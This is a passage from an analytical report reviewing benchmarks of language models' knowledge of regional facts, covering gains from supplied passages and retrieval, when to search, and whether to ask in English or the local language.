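An introduction to the subject that contained the answer raised average accuracy by 69 points on the Cantonese questions and 52 points on the Bavarian ones. An introduction without the answer raised it by 3 points on the Cantonese questions and not at all on the Bavarian ones. If the models had stored most of these facts and only needed a cue to recall them, the introduction without the answer should have helped more. For most of these models, then, the passage seems to have worked by supplying facts they could not otherwise produce.

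Most of the three-point rise on the Cantonese questions comes from gpt-oss-120b, which improved from 12 right answers out of 80 to 21 with the Cantonese introduction and to 23 with both. It also gained the most from the Mandarin introductions in the main test. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to reason before they answer, so this one may have used the text to recall or infer the facts. The smaller gpt-oss-20b answered only three more questions correctly with the Cantonese introduction.

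The other models may still have stored the facts. An introduction is a much weaker cue than the one Calderon and colleagues used in their encoding test, where the article's text ran right up to the missing name. Some models also decline to answer when a supplied text lacks the answer, even if they might have guessed correctly without it. The document-level test therefore shows only that a general reminder of the subject is not enough for these models to answer correctly.

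### Why the recovery shares are generous

The students wrote each question while looking at the passage that the models later received. This makes the passage easier to use than an ordinary text containing the same fact, as is also true of SQuAD's passages.

*NanoKnow* gives an idea of the size of this advantage. It tested the 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model on SQuAD questions whose answers were in the model's training text. An LLM judge accepted 17% of the model's answers from memory, 54% with a 200-word excerpt from a training document that contained the answer, and 74% with the passage the question was written from. The recovery share is therefore 44% with the excerpt, compared with 68% with the original passage. A stronger model would probably lose less with the excerpt, but the 86% and 78% for Qwen2.5 72B are still best taken as upper estimates of what a passage would restore in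 practice.

Some of the remaining errors are weak evidence of poor reading, however. One question asks who commands the Irish Defence Forces and who exercises that command in practice. According to the Cantonese introduction, the president holds the title and the minister for defence usually exercises the powers. Both Llama models and both Qwen models named only the president, while the gpt-oss models gave both. Another question asks who presented a Hong Kong reality show called *5 Kids and a Bloke*. Given the passage, gpt-oss-120b named Tony Hung but left out the five child actors who presented the show with him, and the judge marked the answer wrong. The prompt asked for only the final answer with no explanation, which may have encouraged answers that were too short.

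### Missing from which page?

Each WILOVA-QA question is guaranteed only to ask for a fact missing from the introduction to one standard-language Wikipedia article, although Pei and colleagues describe the dataset as a test of information that the standard-language Wikipedia lacks. After writing each question, the students searched the rest of the article for the answer and found it for 94 of the 294 Cantonese questions (32%) and 78 of the 178 Bavarian ones (44%). The accuracy figures above include these questions.

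The students used a quick text search, which can miss a fact that the article words differently, so the true shares may be higher. *Where's Waldo?* (2026), which compares other Wikipedias with the English one, describes a more thorough method. A language model checks whether the full English article supports the fact, counting translations and paraphrases as matches, but it checks only that one article.

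Most of the articles are not about the region where people speak the variety, such as Guangdong, Guangxi, Hong Kong and Macau for Cantonese, or Bavaria, Austria and South Tyrol for Bavarian. Pei and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 72B's scores on the articles about these regions with its scores on the whole set and concluded that local subjects were no harder. They scored answers with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how close an answer's meaning is to the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. From memory, the model scored 26.0 on the local Cantonese articles and 23.2 on the whole set.

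The LLM judge's verdicts make that conclusion less certain. The table compares articles about the local region with articles about other parts of the world or subjects not tied to any region. It leaves out a small group of articles about the rest of the Chinese- or German-speaking area.

| Qwen2.5 72B, judged accuracy | Questions | Question alone | With local introduction | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
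| Cantonese, local region | 101 | 9.9% | 91.1% | 90% |
| Cantonese, other subjects | 164 | 20.7% | 87.2% | 84% |
| Bavarian, local region | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 80% |
| Bavarian, other subjects | 107 | 16.8% | 79.4% | 75% |

On the Cantonese questions, the model answering from memory was half as accurate on local subjects as on others. On the Bavarian questions there was no difference. BERTScore gives partial credit to answers that resemble the reference, and a wrong place name can resemble the right one, so the judge's scores are probably more reliable. The Cantonese gap is suggestive at most, because the groups are small and several questions often come from the same article.

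With the passage, the model did at least as well on local subjects as on the others in both pairs. It answered 10 of the 101 questions on Cantonese-speaking regions from memory and 92 with the introduction. The study's main result therefore also holds for regional facts, which are a minority of the questions. In an extreme case, Qwen2.5 72B answered none of the 25 questions on Cantonese articles about transport from memory and 24 with the passage.

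### Other languages

Pei and colleagues also tested the same six models on subjects that WILOVA-QA excludes, using 333 questions from ECLeKTic, a 2025 dataset by Goldman and colleagues about Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages. When asked in Mandarin, the models correctly answered 11% to 23% of the questions from memory and 57% to 80% when given the opening of the original article, whatever its language. When asked in German, they correctly answered 8% to 27% from memory and 62% to 83% with the passage. Accuracy on subjects with no article in the language of the question thus follows much the same pattern as accuracy on the facts in WILOVA-QA.

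A larger test covers Bengali, which has more than 250 million speakers. For *From Facts to Folklore*, Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues (2025) collected 5,265 articles by following links from the Bengali Wikipedia's page on Bangladesh. The articles covered subjects from food and religion to politics and sport. Qwen2.5 32B wrote a question for each article, with the article's title as the answer. Six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 27% to 38% of the questions from memory and 66% to 86% when given text from the article.

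The recovery shares ranged from 48% for DeepSeek V3 to 80% for Mistral Small 3.1, which had the lowest score from memory and the highest with the passage. Scoring may explain part of this reversal. Chowdhury and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it contained the exact title, so a model that used another spelling or a synonym lost the point. The type of question may instead have raised scores, because a question whose answer is the subject of the passage is easier than one about a detail within it.

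Chowdhury and colleagues divided the Bengali articles into five groups by page views, and supplying the passage raised accuracy in every group, including the most viewed. Mallen and colleagues had found in 2022 that extra text could lower accuracy on the most popular English subjects, so they proposed looking things up only when needed. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that this policy does not suit Bengali. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because they always supplied the right passage, whereas Mallen and colleagues used a search that could return the wrong text.

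### Newer models

Models have become much better since the six tested in WILOVA-QA, but they still benefit from a supplied passage. On ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that supplying the source page improved the newer models they tested far more than thinking did.

The nearest equivalent to WILOVA-QA for 2026 models is in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026). The paper uses 599 subjects with articles in English and in some of 49 other languages. A language model broke the articles into single factual claims and turned these into questions. One set of 26,572 questions covers facts in the English articles, and another of 44,683 covers facts that the English articles lack or contradict, taken from the articles in other languages.

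They also rewrote the English article for each subject. Their system identifies claims that the English article lacks, sets aside any that contradict it, and adds the rest to the appropriate sections. The table shows the average accuracy of seven open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B.

| Average of seven models | Facts in the English article | Facts only in other editions |
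|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 35.8% | 36.9% |
| With the original English article | 92.0% | 29.5% |
| With the rewritten English article | 87.7% | 69.2% |

For facts in the English article, supplying that article restored 88% of the lost accuracy, about as much as the best results on WILOVA-QA. For facts from the other editions, supplying the rewritten article restored 51%. Part of this shortfall comes from the rewritten articles, which contained about 89% of the claims in the foreign ones and left out the contradicted facts that some questions ask about. They were also more than twice as long as the originals, so the model had to find a single sentence in a long article.

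In the top row of the table, the models recalled facts missing from the English article just as well as facts it contained, so a fact's absence from one article may have little to do with whether a model can recall it. This is a problem for WILOVA-QA, which has no control group of facts that appear in both introductions. Without one, its low closed-book scores cannot show that the models failed because the standard-language page lacked the fact. Small details from an encyclopedia may be hard to remember wherever they appear.

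Whether the subject itself is known in a large language may matter more. *WikiOriginQA* (Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues, 2026) sorts subjects by origin, assigning each to the language whose Wikipedia edition first created an article on it. The hot spring at Kusatsu, for example, should be assigned to Japanese. In a manual check, 96 of the 108 Japanese questions concerned things from Japan, so this method identifies regional knowledge more directly than a comparison of two pages does.

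The study tested models only from memory. GPT-5 gave exactly the expected answer to 29 of the 108 Japanese questions, and the researchers accepted another 14 answers on inspection, mostly ones that were spelled differently. Its total was 40%, compared with 12% for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. In most languages, models did better on subjects that also had an English article, though Haneda and colleagues caution that such subjects may be easier. Their finding is compatible with Martin and Van Durme's, whose subjects all had an English article. A model may learn a good deal about a subject that many people write about in English, including details that the English Wikipedia leaves out.

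Martin and Van Durme also gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, 100 hard questions that a group of open-weight models had failed from memory. At maximum reasoning effort, it answered 13 correctly from memory and 62 with the rewritten article, a recovery share of 56%. With the original English article, which should not contain the answers, it answered 32 correctly. Gemma 4 31B rose only from 0 to 4 with the original article. On the full set of such questions, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 declined to answer about 70% of the time when they had the original article, so they scored lower than they did from memory.

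The rise from 13 to 32 resembles gpt-oss-120b's rise on the Cantonese questions, though this model was released about a year later. It fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that the strongest models have stored many facts they cannot recall from the question alone. But some of the 19 extra answers may be inferences from the article, or facts that the automatic filter wrongly marked as missing from it.

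## How much accuracy returns when the system must find the passage itself?

The tests above supplied the right passage. A person who asks an assistant where the name Hiatamadl comes from does not attach the Bavarian Wikipedia article, so the assistant has to search for it and may find a different text.

### Finding the passage and reading it

The accuracy of a system that searches before every answer is a weighted average:

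A_r = h × A_s + (1 − h) × A_n

A_r is accuracy with retrieval, and h is the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the answer. A_s is accuracy on those questions, and A_n is accuracy on the rest.

In the invented region A, the model answered 20% of the questions correctly from memory and 80% with a supplied passage. Suppose that a search finds a passage with the answer for 60 of 100 questions, and the model gets 80% of those right, which makes 48. For the other 40, the search returns a passage without the answer, and the model gets only 5% right, which makes 2. The total is 50, the figure used earlier for RAG in this region. The 5% is lower than the 20% from memory because a passage without the answer can lead the model to pick a wrong name from it or, like Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 above, to decline to answer.

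The formula also gives the gain from improving the search or the model. If the search succeeded for 80 questions instead of 60, accuracy would rise from 50% to 65%. If the model instead answered 90% of questions correctly when given a good passage, accuracy would rise to 56%. If the model ignored useless passages and answered those questions as well as it does from memory, accuracy would also rise to 56%.

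Mallen and colleagues published enough data in *When Not to Trust Language Models* to fill in the formula for a real system, though an old one. They tested GPT-3 davinci-003, an OpenAI model of 2022, on PopQA, their set of 14,000 questions made from Wikidata entries. The search program Contriever added the one Wikipedia paragraph that matched each question best. The researchers sorted the questions by whether the model was right with and without the paragraph, and counted how often the paragraph contained the answer in each group. Combining the groups gives these approximate figures:

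| GPT-3 davinci-003 on PopQA | Paragraph contains the answer | Paragraph lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 42% | 58% |
| Accuracy from memory | 51% | 22% |
| Accuracy with the paragraph | 84% | 10% |

Overall accuracy rose from 34% to 41%. The good paragraphs added almost 14 points, and the useless ones subtracted nearly 7.

The model could already answer from memory half the questions for which the search found the answer, but only about a fifth of those for which it did not. Subjects that many people write about are easier both to remember and to look up, so a search tends to fail on the questions that a model is least able to answer from memory. This is a particular problem for regional facts. Because the questions for which the search succeeds are not a random sample, multiplying a supplied-passage score by a search success rate gives only an estimate of accuracy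 with search.

The value of h also depends on what counts as finding the answer. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. With ten excerpts per question, their search found at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but every needed fact for only 19%. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 scored 60% with this search and 86% when the prompt always included the right articles, mixed with 20 others. The questions were not regional, but a question about local history can easily need two sources, such as one for a building's architect and another for the architect's birthplace.

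### Searching a national Wikipedia

CUS-QA, the Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian dataset, makes searching fairly easy because every answer appears somewhere in the local Wikipedia. Each question writer saw random articles from a pool of those that exist only in the local language or are about places in the country. The writers could skip an article or follow its links, and between two thirds and three quarters of the text questions came from pages outside the pool. All the writers grew up in the country they wrote about, but all were students living in the Czech Republic, so the questions reflect what students consider common knowledge. The research team then checked every question and threw out 22%, leaving 2,807 text questions, each with an English translation. The retrieval test does not use a smaller set of questions about photographs.

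GPT-5 was the strongest of the models that Libovický and colleagues tested on answering from memory. When asked in the local language, it correctly answered 83.1% of the Czech questions, 73.3% of the Slovak ones and 73.2% of the Ukrainian ones. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B scored 60.0%, 47.7% and 52.2%, and Mistral 7B scored 22.9%, 14.4% and 24.6%. Llama 3.3 70B also judged all the answers, including its own, although the researchers compared its judgments with human ones.

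For the retrieval test, the researchers split each local Wikipedia into chunks of 512 tokens, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by a tenth. A separate model turned each chunk and each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, the system put the three chunks with the most similar embeddings in the prompt. The researchers ran this test on the development set, a separate half of the data, so all the scores in the table come from that set. Each cell shows accuracy from memory and then with retrieval.

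| Questions in the local language | Czech | Slovak | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.5 → 65.9 | 43.8 → 76.9 | 54.5 → 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 52.3 | 18.3 → 69.8 | 23.4 → 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.6 → 50.4 | 13.6 → 71.2 | 21.8 → 46.0 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 35.5 → 37.7 | 30.2 → 68.5 | 26.8 → 27.3 |

With retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 59% of its lost accuracy in Slovak, 20% in Czech and 9% in Ukrainian. Slovak, its worst language when answering from memory, became its best. Mistral 7B's gap behind Llama in Slovak shrank from 30 points to less than 6.

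Libovický and colleagues think that Slovak gained most because its Wikipedia is smaller and its articles are shorter, which makes the search more accurate and the prompts shorter. Their page counts imply about 255,000 articles in Slovak, 575,000 in Czech and 1.4 million in Ukrainian. All four models gained most in Slovak, less in Czech and least in Ukrainian. A smaller collection has fewer passages that resemble the right one and could take one of the three places in the prompt.

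EuroLLM's results support the point about shorter prompts. It gained 38 points in Slovak but only 2 in Czech, where Mistral 7B gained 28 with the same search. The Czech search must therefore have found many useful chunks that EuroLLM didn't use. The researchers suspect that EuroLLM handles long inputs badly.

The study does not report h, the share of questions for which the search found the answer, so the size of the search effect remains unknown. The formula still gives a lower limit for h if we assume that Mistral 7B does no better with a useless passage than from memory. Under that assumption, the search must have found the answer for at least two thirds of the Slovak questions for the model to reach 71.2%. The same calculation gives at least 36% for Czech and 31% for Ukrainian, but the true figures could be much higher.

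With English questions about Ukraine, retrieval lowered the scores of three of the four models. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 54.3% to 51.2% and EuroLLM from 29.1% to 19.2%, while Mistral 7B gained a point. The researchers read the answers and found that the models often replied in Ukrainian, despite an instruction to use the language of the question. The models may sometimes have found and understood the right passage, so the drop is poor evidence that the search failed. The Ukrainian answers would still not help someone who reads only English very much.

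In Czech, retrieval did not make up for the difference between a weaker and a stronger model. GPT-5 answering from memory scored 17 points higher on the test questions than Llama 3.3 70B with retrieval did on the development questions. Llama's scores from memory on the two sets differ by less than 4 points, so most of the gap is probably not due to the different questions. In Slovak, the two systems scored about the same.

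### Plain text or a knowledge graph

Searching is even easier in the LatamQA test. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) describe the dataset in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*. They collected Wikipedia articles by starting from category pages such as "Cultura de Chile". A sociologist removed irrelevant categories, and gpt-oss-120b then wrote a multiple-choice question with three wrong options from each article. The dataset has 23,499 questions on 20 Latin American countries. From memory, Mistral Large answered 85.4% of the Spanish-language questions correctly and Qwen2.5 14B 68.8%. All the models did better on a comparable set of questions about Spain.

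Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, used 5,848 of the Spanish articles, in eight categories such as music, film and food. They chose a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, so that its answers from memory would leave room for improvement. They compared ordinary text retrieval with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples, as Wikidata does. A language model extracted the triples from the articles.

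| Qwen2.5 3B on LatamQA | Accuracy | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 60.2% | – |
| Most similar triples from the graph, as text | 75.6% | 39% |
| Connected part of the graph, with a trained encoder | 89.7% | 74% |
| Plain text, searching the whole category | 93.4% | 83% |
| Plain text, searching only the source article | 96.7% | 92% |

In the main comparison, accuracy was only 3.3 points lower when the system had to search for the source article than when the search was limited to the right article. This loss is much smaller than the CUS-QA results suggest, and the set-up explains most of the difference. The system searched only the article's own category, which held between 140 and 1,515 articles, and retrieved the five best chunks of up to 512 tokens. The search query also included the four answer options. The researchers reason correctly that this favours no option over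 the others, but it also means that every query contained the correct answer. Someone asking their own question would not have a list of options to include. The multiple-choice format also made the questions easier.

The graph lost accuracy mainly when the program turned the articles into triples, since limiting the search to triples from the source article raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. But the graph needed prompts of only about 875 tokens, compared with 2,814 for plain text. It also beat plain text on food questions, 93.0% to 87.4%. Poulenard and colleagues suggest this is because many food articles use similar words, which makes text search less reliable. For single facts, the results favour keeping the original text unless long prompts are too expensive.

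### Searching the open web

A web search covers far more text than a Wikipedia index, but the answer may not be online in a form that a search engine can find. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested this with 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Of these, 6,120 came from census and other official statistics, 4,000 from local Reddit forums and 4,662 from local news. OpenAI's o3 wrote the forum and news questions, following instructions that included example questions, such as which consulting firm a town hired to evaluate its zoning.

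The test covered GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, with and without their developers' own search tools. GPT-4o mini judged the non-numerical answers and agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample of 200. A numerical answer counted as right if it was within 2% of the true value.

| | Non-numerical: right | Non-numerical: answered | Numerical: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, memory only | 47.0% | 100.0% | 6.2% |
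| GPT-4.1 with web search | 35.6% | 92.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, memory only | 52.5% | 100.0% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 56.8% | 91.7% | 12.8% |

Searching lowered GPT-4.1's score on the non-numerical questions by 11.4 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 4.3. The abstract reports a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but this equals the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search (56.8%) and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it (43.2%). The paper's 5.3-point gain for Gemini on numerical questions comes from the same comparison, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% both with and without search. Comparing the two models mixes the effect of search with the effect of model size, so 4.3 points is the better estimate for the non-numerical questions.

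With search, both models sometimes declined to answer, which they had never done from memory. Gao and colleagues infer that retrieved text can make a model less certain. Refusals explain only part of GPT-4.1's loss. If the judge marked refusals as wrong, GPT-4.1 was right on about 38% of the questions it answered, still well below its 47% from memory. The same calculation for Gemini gives about 62%, compared with 52.5% from memory. Declining can be sensible when the evidence is poor, but a single accuracy score does not show this.

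Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to how well each uses retrieved text. The test cannot establish this, because each model also had a different search tool and the study does not report how often either tool found the answer, so GPT-4.1 may have received worse pages. The researchers stress that many of the answers come from county newsletters, small news outlets and forum threads, which search engines rarely index fully. Both systems also got most of the numerical questions wrong, even though the answers are in public statistics. Such a question might ask for the share of a county's cropland that farmers fertilised in 2022, and a search engine is unlikely to return the table cell that holds the answer.

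In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found similarly small gains outside the United States. Their benchmark has 1,064 questions in 11 languages, including English, Chinese, Thai and Malay. Native speakers wrote the questions from local encyclopedias, official websites, dictionaries, academic papers and media. The questions cover five cultural themes at three levels of difficulty, and each has one short answer that does not change over time. The researchers sent a question back for review if GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, a ByteDance model, answered it too easily, so the benchmark probably underestimates what models know about these cultures.

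Twenty-one models answered each question five times from memory, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored highest, with 67.9% of its answers fully correct, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.1%. The lowest score was 24.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.5%, but it did not commit to an answer on 38.8% of the questions and was right on 64.5% of those it attempted. On a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, it scored 68.9 in French and 11.3 in Chinese. The mix of difficulty levels differs between languages, so these scores are better for comparing models within a language than for ranking the languages.

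The researchers also asked whether the models knew when they were likely to be wrong. They grouped answers by the confidence that the model stated and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its share of all answers. A model that is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level, has an error of zero. GPT-5.2 had the lowest error, at 34.1 points, and Qwen3-Next had the highest, at 68.2. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated a confidence above 90%. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated, but an average gap of 34 points is large for a system whose users cannot check the answers.

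Chen and colleagues tested retrieval by giving a few of the models results from the same web-search system. GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored 39.0% in the main test, so the retrieval test must have used different questions or scoring, and only the gains are usable. Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing because the researchers could not connect it to the search system. In a separate check, search raised a score from 21.1 to 25.9. Translating the questions into English raised it to 25.5 without search, and adding search to the translated questions improved it very little.

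Chen and colleagues blame both poorly indexed local sources and models that do not connect the evidence with the question. They also don't report how often the search found the answer, so it is unclear which problem is larger. Finding the evidence seems to be a serious obstacle, at least in English, because they found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages. A system that searches mostly English pages would therefore have little chance of doing well on this benchmark.

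In CUS-QA, weak models from 2023 and 2024 gained 20 to 58 points from a simple search, except for EuroLLM in two languages, because the collection was sure to contain the answer. By contrast, GPT-5.2 gained at most 5 points from searching the whole web. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ, but it suggests that a well-chosen local collection can help more with regional facts than a better model or a larger index.

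### Deciding when to search

On 10% of the PopQA questions, GPT-3 was right from memory and wrong after reading the retrieved paragraph. A system that knew when to leave the search out could have kept those answers. According to the decomposition, searching raises average accuracy when

h > (A_c − A_n) / (A_s − A_n)

where A_c is closed-book accuracy. In region A, this gives (20 − 5) / (80 − 5), so the search pays off if it finds the answer for more than 20% of the questions. The earlier example also included widely known facts, on which the model scored 75% from memory and 95% with a passage. If it scored 55% with a useless passage, the search would have to succeed for more than half of those questions. A search tool that succeeds 40% of the time would then help with regional facts and do harm with famous ones.

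*When Not to Trust Language Models*, by Mallen and colleagues, describes a system that searches only if the subject of the question has fewer monthly Wikipedia page views than a threshold. The researchers set a separate threshold for each type of question, such as who directed a film, by choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on a development set. The best version answered 46.5% of PopQA correctly, 5.3 points more than any system that treated all questions alike. For popular subjects, this version had GPT-3 write its own background paragraph instead of searching. With GPT-3 and an ordinary keyword search, the system searched on only 40% of the questions. Small models had to search nearly every time because they had memorized too little to do better without it.

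Page views are a poor guide to what a model knows about a region. A singer whom every Czech knows may look obscure in the English page counts, and the system would then search, which is usually the right choice. Counts from a local Wikipedia can do more harm, because a subject can look famous although the model knows little about it, and the system would then wrongly rely on memory. This matters because, in Chowdhury and colleagues' Bengali results, passages helped even with the most viewed subjects. A threshold for regional questions should therefore come from testing the model on questions from that region.

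Later rules for when to search rely on the model's own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats retrieval as useful when it removes more uncertainty than it adds. One method in that survey, FLARE, drafts the next sentence and searches if the model gave any word in it a low probability. *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025) reports that such triggers can roughly halve the number of searches with a small loss of accuracy. Always searching gave an F1 score of 0.552, compared with 0.524 for the most efficient trigger. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods on six datasets and found that simple estimates of uncertainty often produced answers as good as those of more complicated systems, with less computation.

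Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, returned to clues in the question itself. They trained classifiers on features such as the question's type, its complexity and the popularity of the things it mentions. These classifiers need no extra calls to the language model. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's responses contained the right answer on three of their datasets, with 500 questions in each.

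| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 17.6% | 63.6% |
| Always search | 49.6% | 31.2% | 61.0% |
| Popularity rule | 49.8% | 31.2% | 63.2% |
| Best of the other rules | 51.2% | 31.4% | 66.6% |
| Perfect choice for each question | 60.8% | 36.0% | 73.6% |

On Natural Questions and SQuAD, the popularity rule searched for at least 92% of the questions, so it hardly differed from always searching. On TriviaQA, where searching lowered accuracy overall, it searched for 15%. No rule came near the accuracy of a perfect choice of when to search, so better decisions alone could still make the system much more accurate. All the datasets are in English and none is regional.

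Rules based on uncertainty have an extra problem with regional questions, because models can be very confident in wrong answers. On MSQA, most models stated more than 90% confidence in answers that were right less than half the time. A rule that relies on this confidence will skip many searches that the model needs. FLARE uses word probabilities instead, which may be more informative, but the studies described here did not test them on regional facts.

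In many commercial products, the model now decides whether to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five such products on 200 questions about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the models could not have learned in training, and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and only 2 of the 200 questions about widely known facts. Mistral Small searched for only about 20% of the news questions, and was right on 38 of the 39 it searched for. On the rest it often chose the option "not enough information", so it seems to have detected that it lacked the answer but still did not search.

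Part of this skill came from cues in the questions' wording. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", but only one of the other questions did. The researchers scored decisions about the news questions from −1 to 1, adding points for searching and answering correctly and deducting them for failing to search when needed. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on the questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. A question about the origin of a folk dance's name contains no such cue and looks like ordinary trivia. The study did not include old, obscure facts, so it doesn't show whether these products would search for them.

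Another approach is to train the model to decide whether to search. *AdaSearch* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. One of its prompts tells the model to answer from memory. If the model tries to search anyway, the system rejects the attempt and makes it try again.

Search can improve a model's accuracy while making it more likely to answer questions that have no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Access to a Wikipedia search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the models correctly declined to answer 47.7% of the time with search, down from 54.7% without it. When o4-mini could search up to 19 times, its accuracy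 stopped improving after about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at declining to answer.

A regional question can resemble these unanswerable ones if the answer survives only in people's memories or in an undigitised archive. Xie and colleagues found that models declined to answer much more often when the search results included text indicating that the question had no answer. Websites rarely state that the origin of a village custom is unrecorded, so a search is more likely to return pages about a similar custom in another village, and the model may answer from those.

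## Does the language of the question and of the passage matter?

A search may find a page about a village custom, but the page may be in a different language from the question. A person in Munich might ask about the Hiatamadl in German, and a tourist might ask in English, when the answer appears only in a Bavarian text. The language of the question may change what a model recalls from memory, and the language of the passage may change how well the model reads it. Many multilingual benchmarks vary both at once, so their scores combine the two effects.

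### Asking in English or in the local language

Judged by raw scores, the language of the question often seems to matter little, or English seems to be the better choice. On CUS-QA, Llama 3.3 70B, answering from memory, scored almost the same on the Ukrainian and English versions of the questions about Ukraine. On MSQA, translating the questions into English raised one score by about four points. Zhang and colleagues argue that such comparisons mix two opposing influences. A model usually understands English better than other languages, but it may have learned about local matters mostly from text in the local language.

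To separate these influences, the researchers tested 79 models in 13 languages, from Chinese and French to Nepali and Telugu, on two kinds of multiple-choice question. The general questions need no local knowledge and come from Global-MMLU, a set of English exam questions with translations. The cultural questions come from exams and other local sources in each country, and native speakers kept only those that require local knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions into English, and the researchers discarded any translation that the native speakers rated below good. Each model answered both kinds of question in the local language and in English.

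The researchers scored the answers with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of the question and θ is the ability of the language model. Each question has the same difficulty in both languages. Each language model has a separate ability for each kind of question in each language, and the researchers compare these abilities:

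GlobalGap = θ(general, local language) − θ(general, English)

LocalGap = θ(cultural, local language) − θ(cultural, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

The GlobalGap estimates how much a model loses because it handles the local language worse than English. The LocalGap combines this loss with any benefit from asking about local matters in the local language. The difference between the two gaps is that benefit.

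Telugu and Nepali, the two languages in the study with the fewest digital resources, had an average GlobalGap of −1.22 and an average LocalGap of −0.27. These are differences in log-odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If a model with these gaps answered 70% of the general questions and 60% of the cultural ones correctly in English, the formula would give its accuracy in the local language.

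| | In English | In the local language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 70% | 41% | −1.22 |
| Cultural questions | 60% | 53% | −0.27 |

The KnowledgeGap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. On the cultural questions, the model reached 53% in the local language, 7 points behind English. If these questions had suffered the same loss as the general ones, accuracy in the local language would have fallen to 31%, so something about asking in the local language made up most of the loss. Looking only at the cultural questions would therefore give the misleading impression that the model knows the local culture better in English.

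This pattern was nearly universal. The GlobalGap averaged −0.79 and was never positive, even in Chinese and French. The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. The LocalGap varied much more. It averaged +0.48 in Chinese and +0.42 in French, but was close to zero or negative in most other languages. It also depended on who built the model. Six Chinese-built models averaged +1.07 in Chinese, compared with +0.28 for the other models, and two models from the United Arab Emirates averaged +0.82 in Arabic, compared with −0.12 for the other models.

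LocalGap is the relevant measure for someone deciding which language to ask in, because it includes the loss from weaker language skills, which affects the answers whatever its cause. The choice is easier with the strongest models. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lose so little outside English that they answered cultural questions better in the local language in most of the 13 languages.

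Further training in one language can have a similar effect on smaller models. Zhang and colleagues compared five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic with general models tested in the same languages. All five adapted models had a positive LocalGap, while the general models averaged close to zero or below. The KnowledgeGap rose for Greek and Polish but fell slightly for Persian and Arabic. The researchers infer that the Persian and Arabic training improved the models' command of the language but added little knowledge of the culture.

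The size of the KnowledgeGap is less certain than its direction, partly because of how the questions were translated. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, while the cultural questions were translated from the local language into English. If translation makes a question even slightly harder, the GlobalGap comes out too low and the LocalGap too high, and both errors enlarge the KnowledgeGap. Exam questions may also have appeared on the web in their original language, and a model that had memorised them there would do better in that language. Checking the translations reduces the errors from translation but not those from memorisation.

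The test was also entirely multiple-choice, so it measured recognition. Some sets of cultural questions were small, with 73 in Japanese and 75 in Polish. Still, the results fit the earlier finding that a model may have stored a fact but be unable to recall it without a suitable cue, and the local language may be one such cue.

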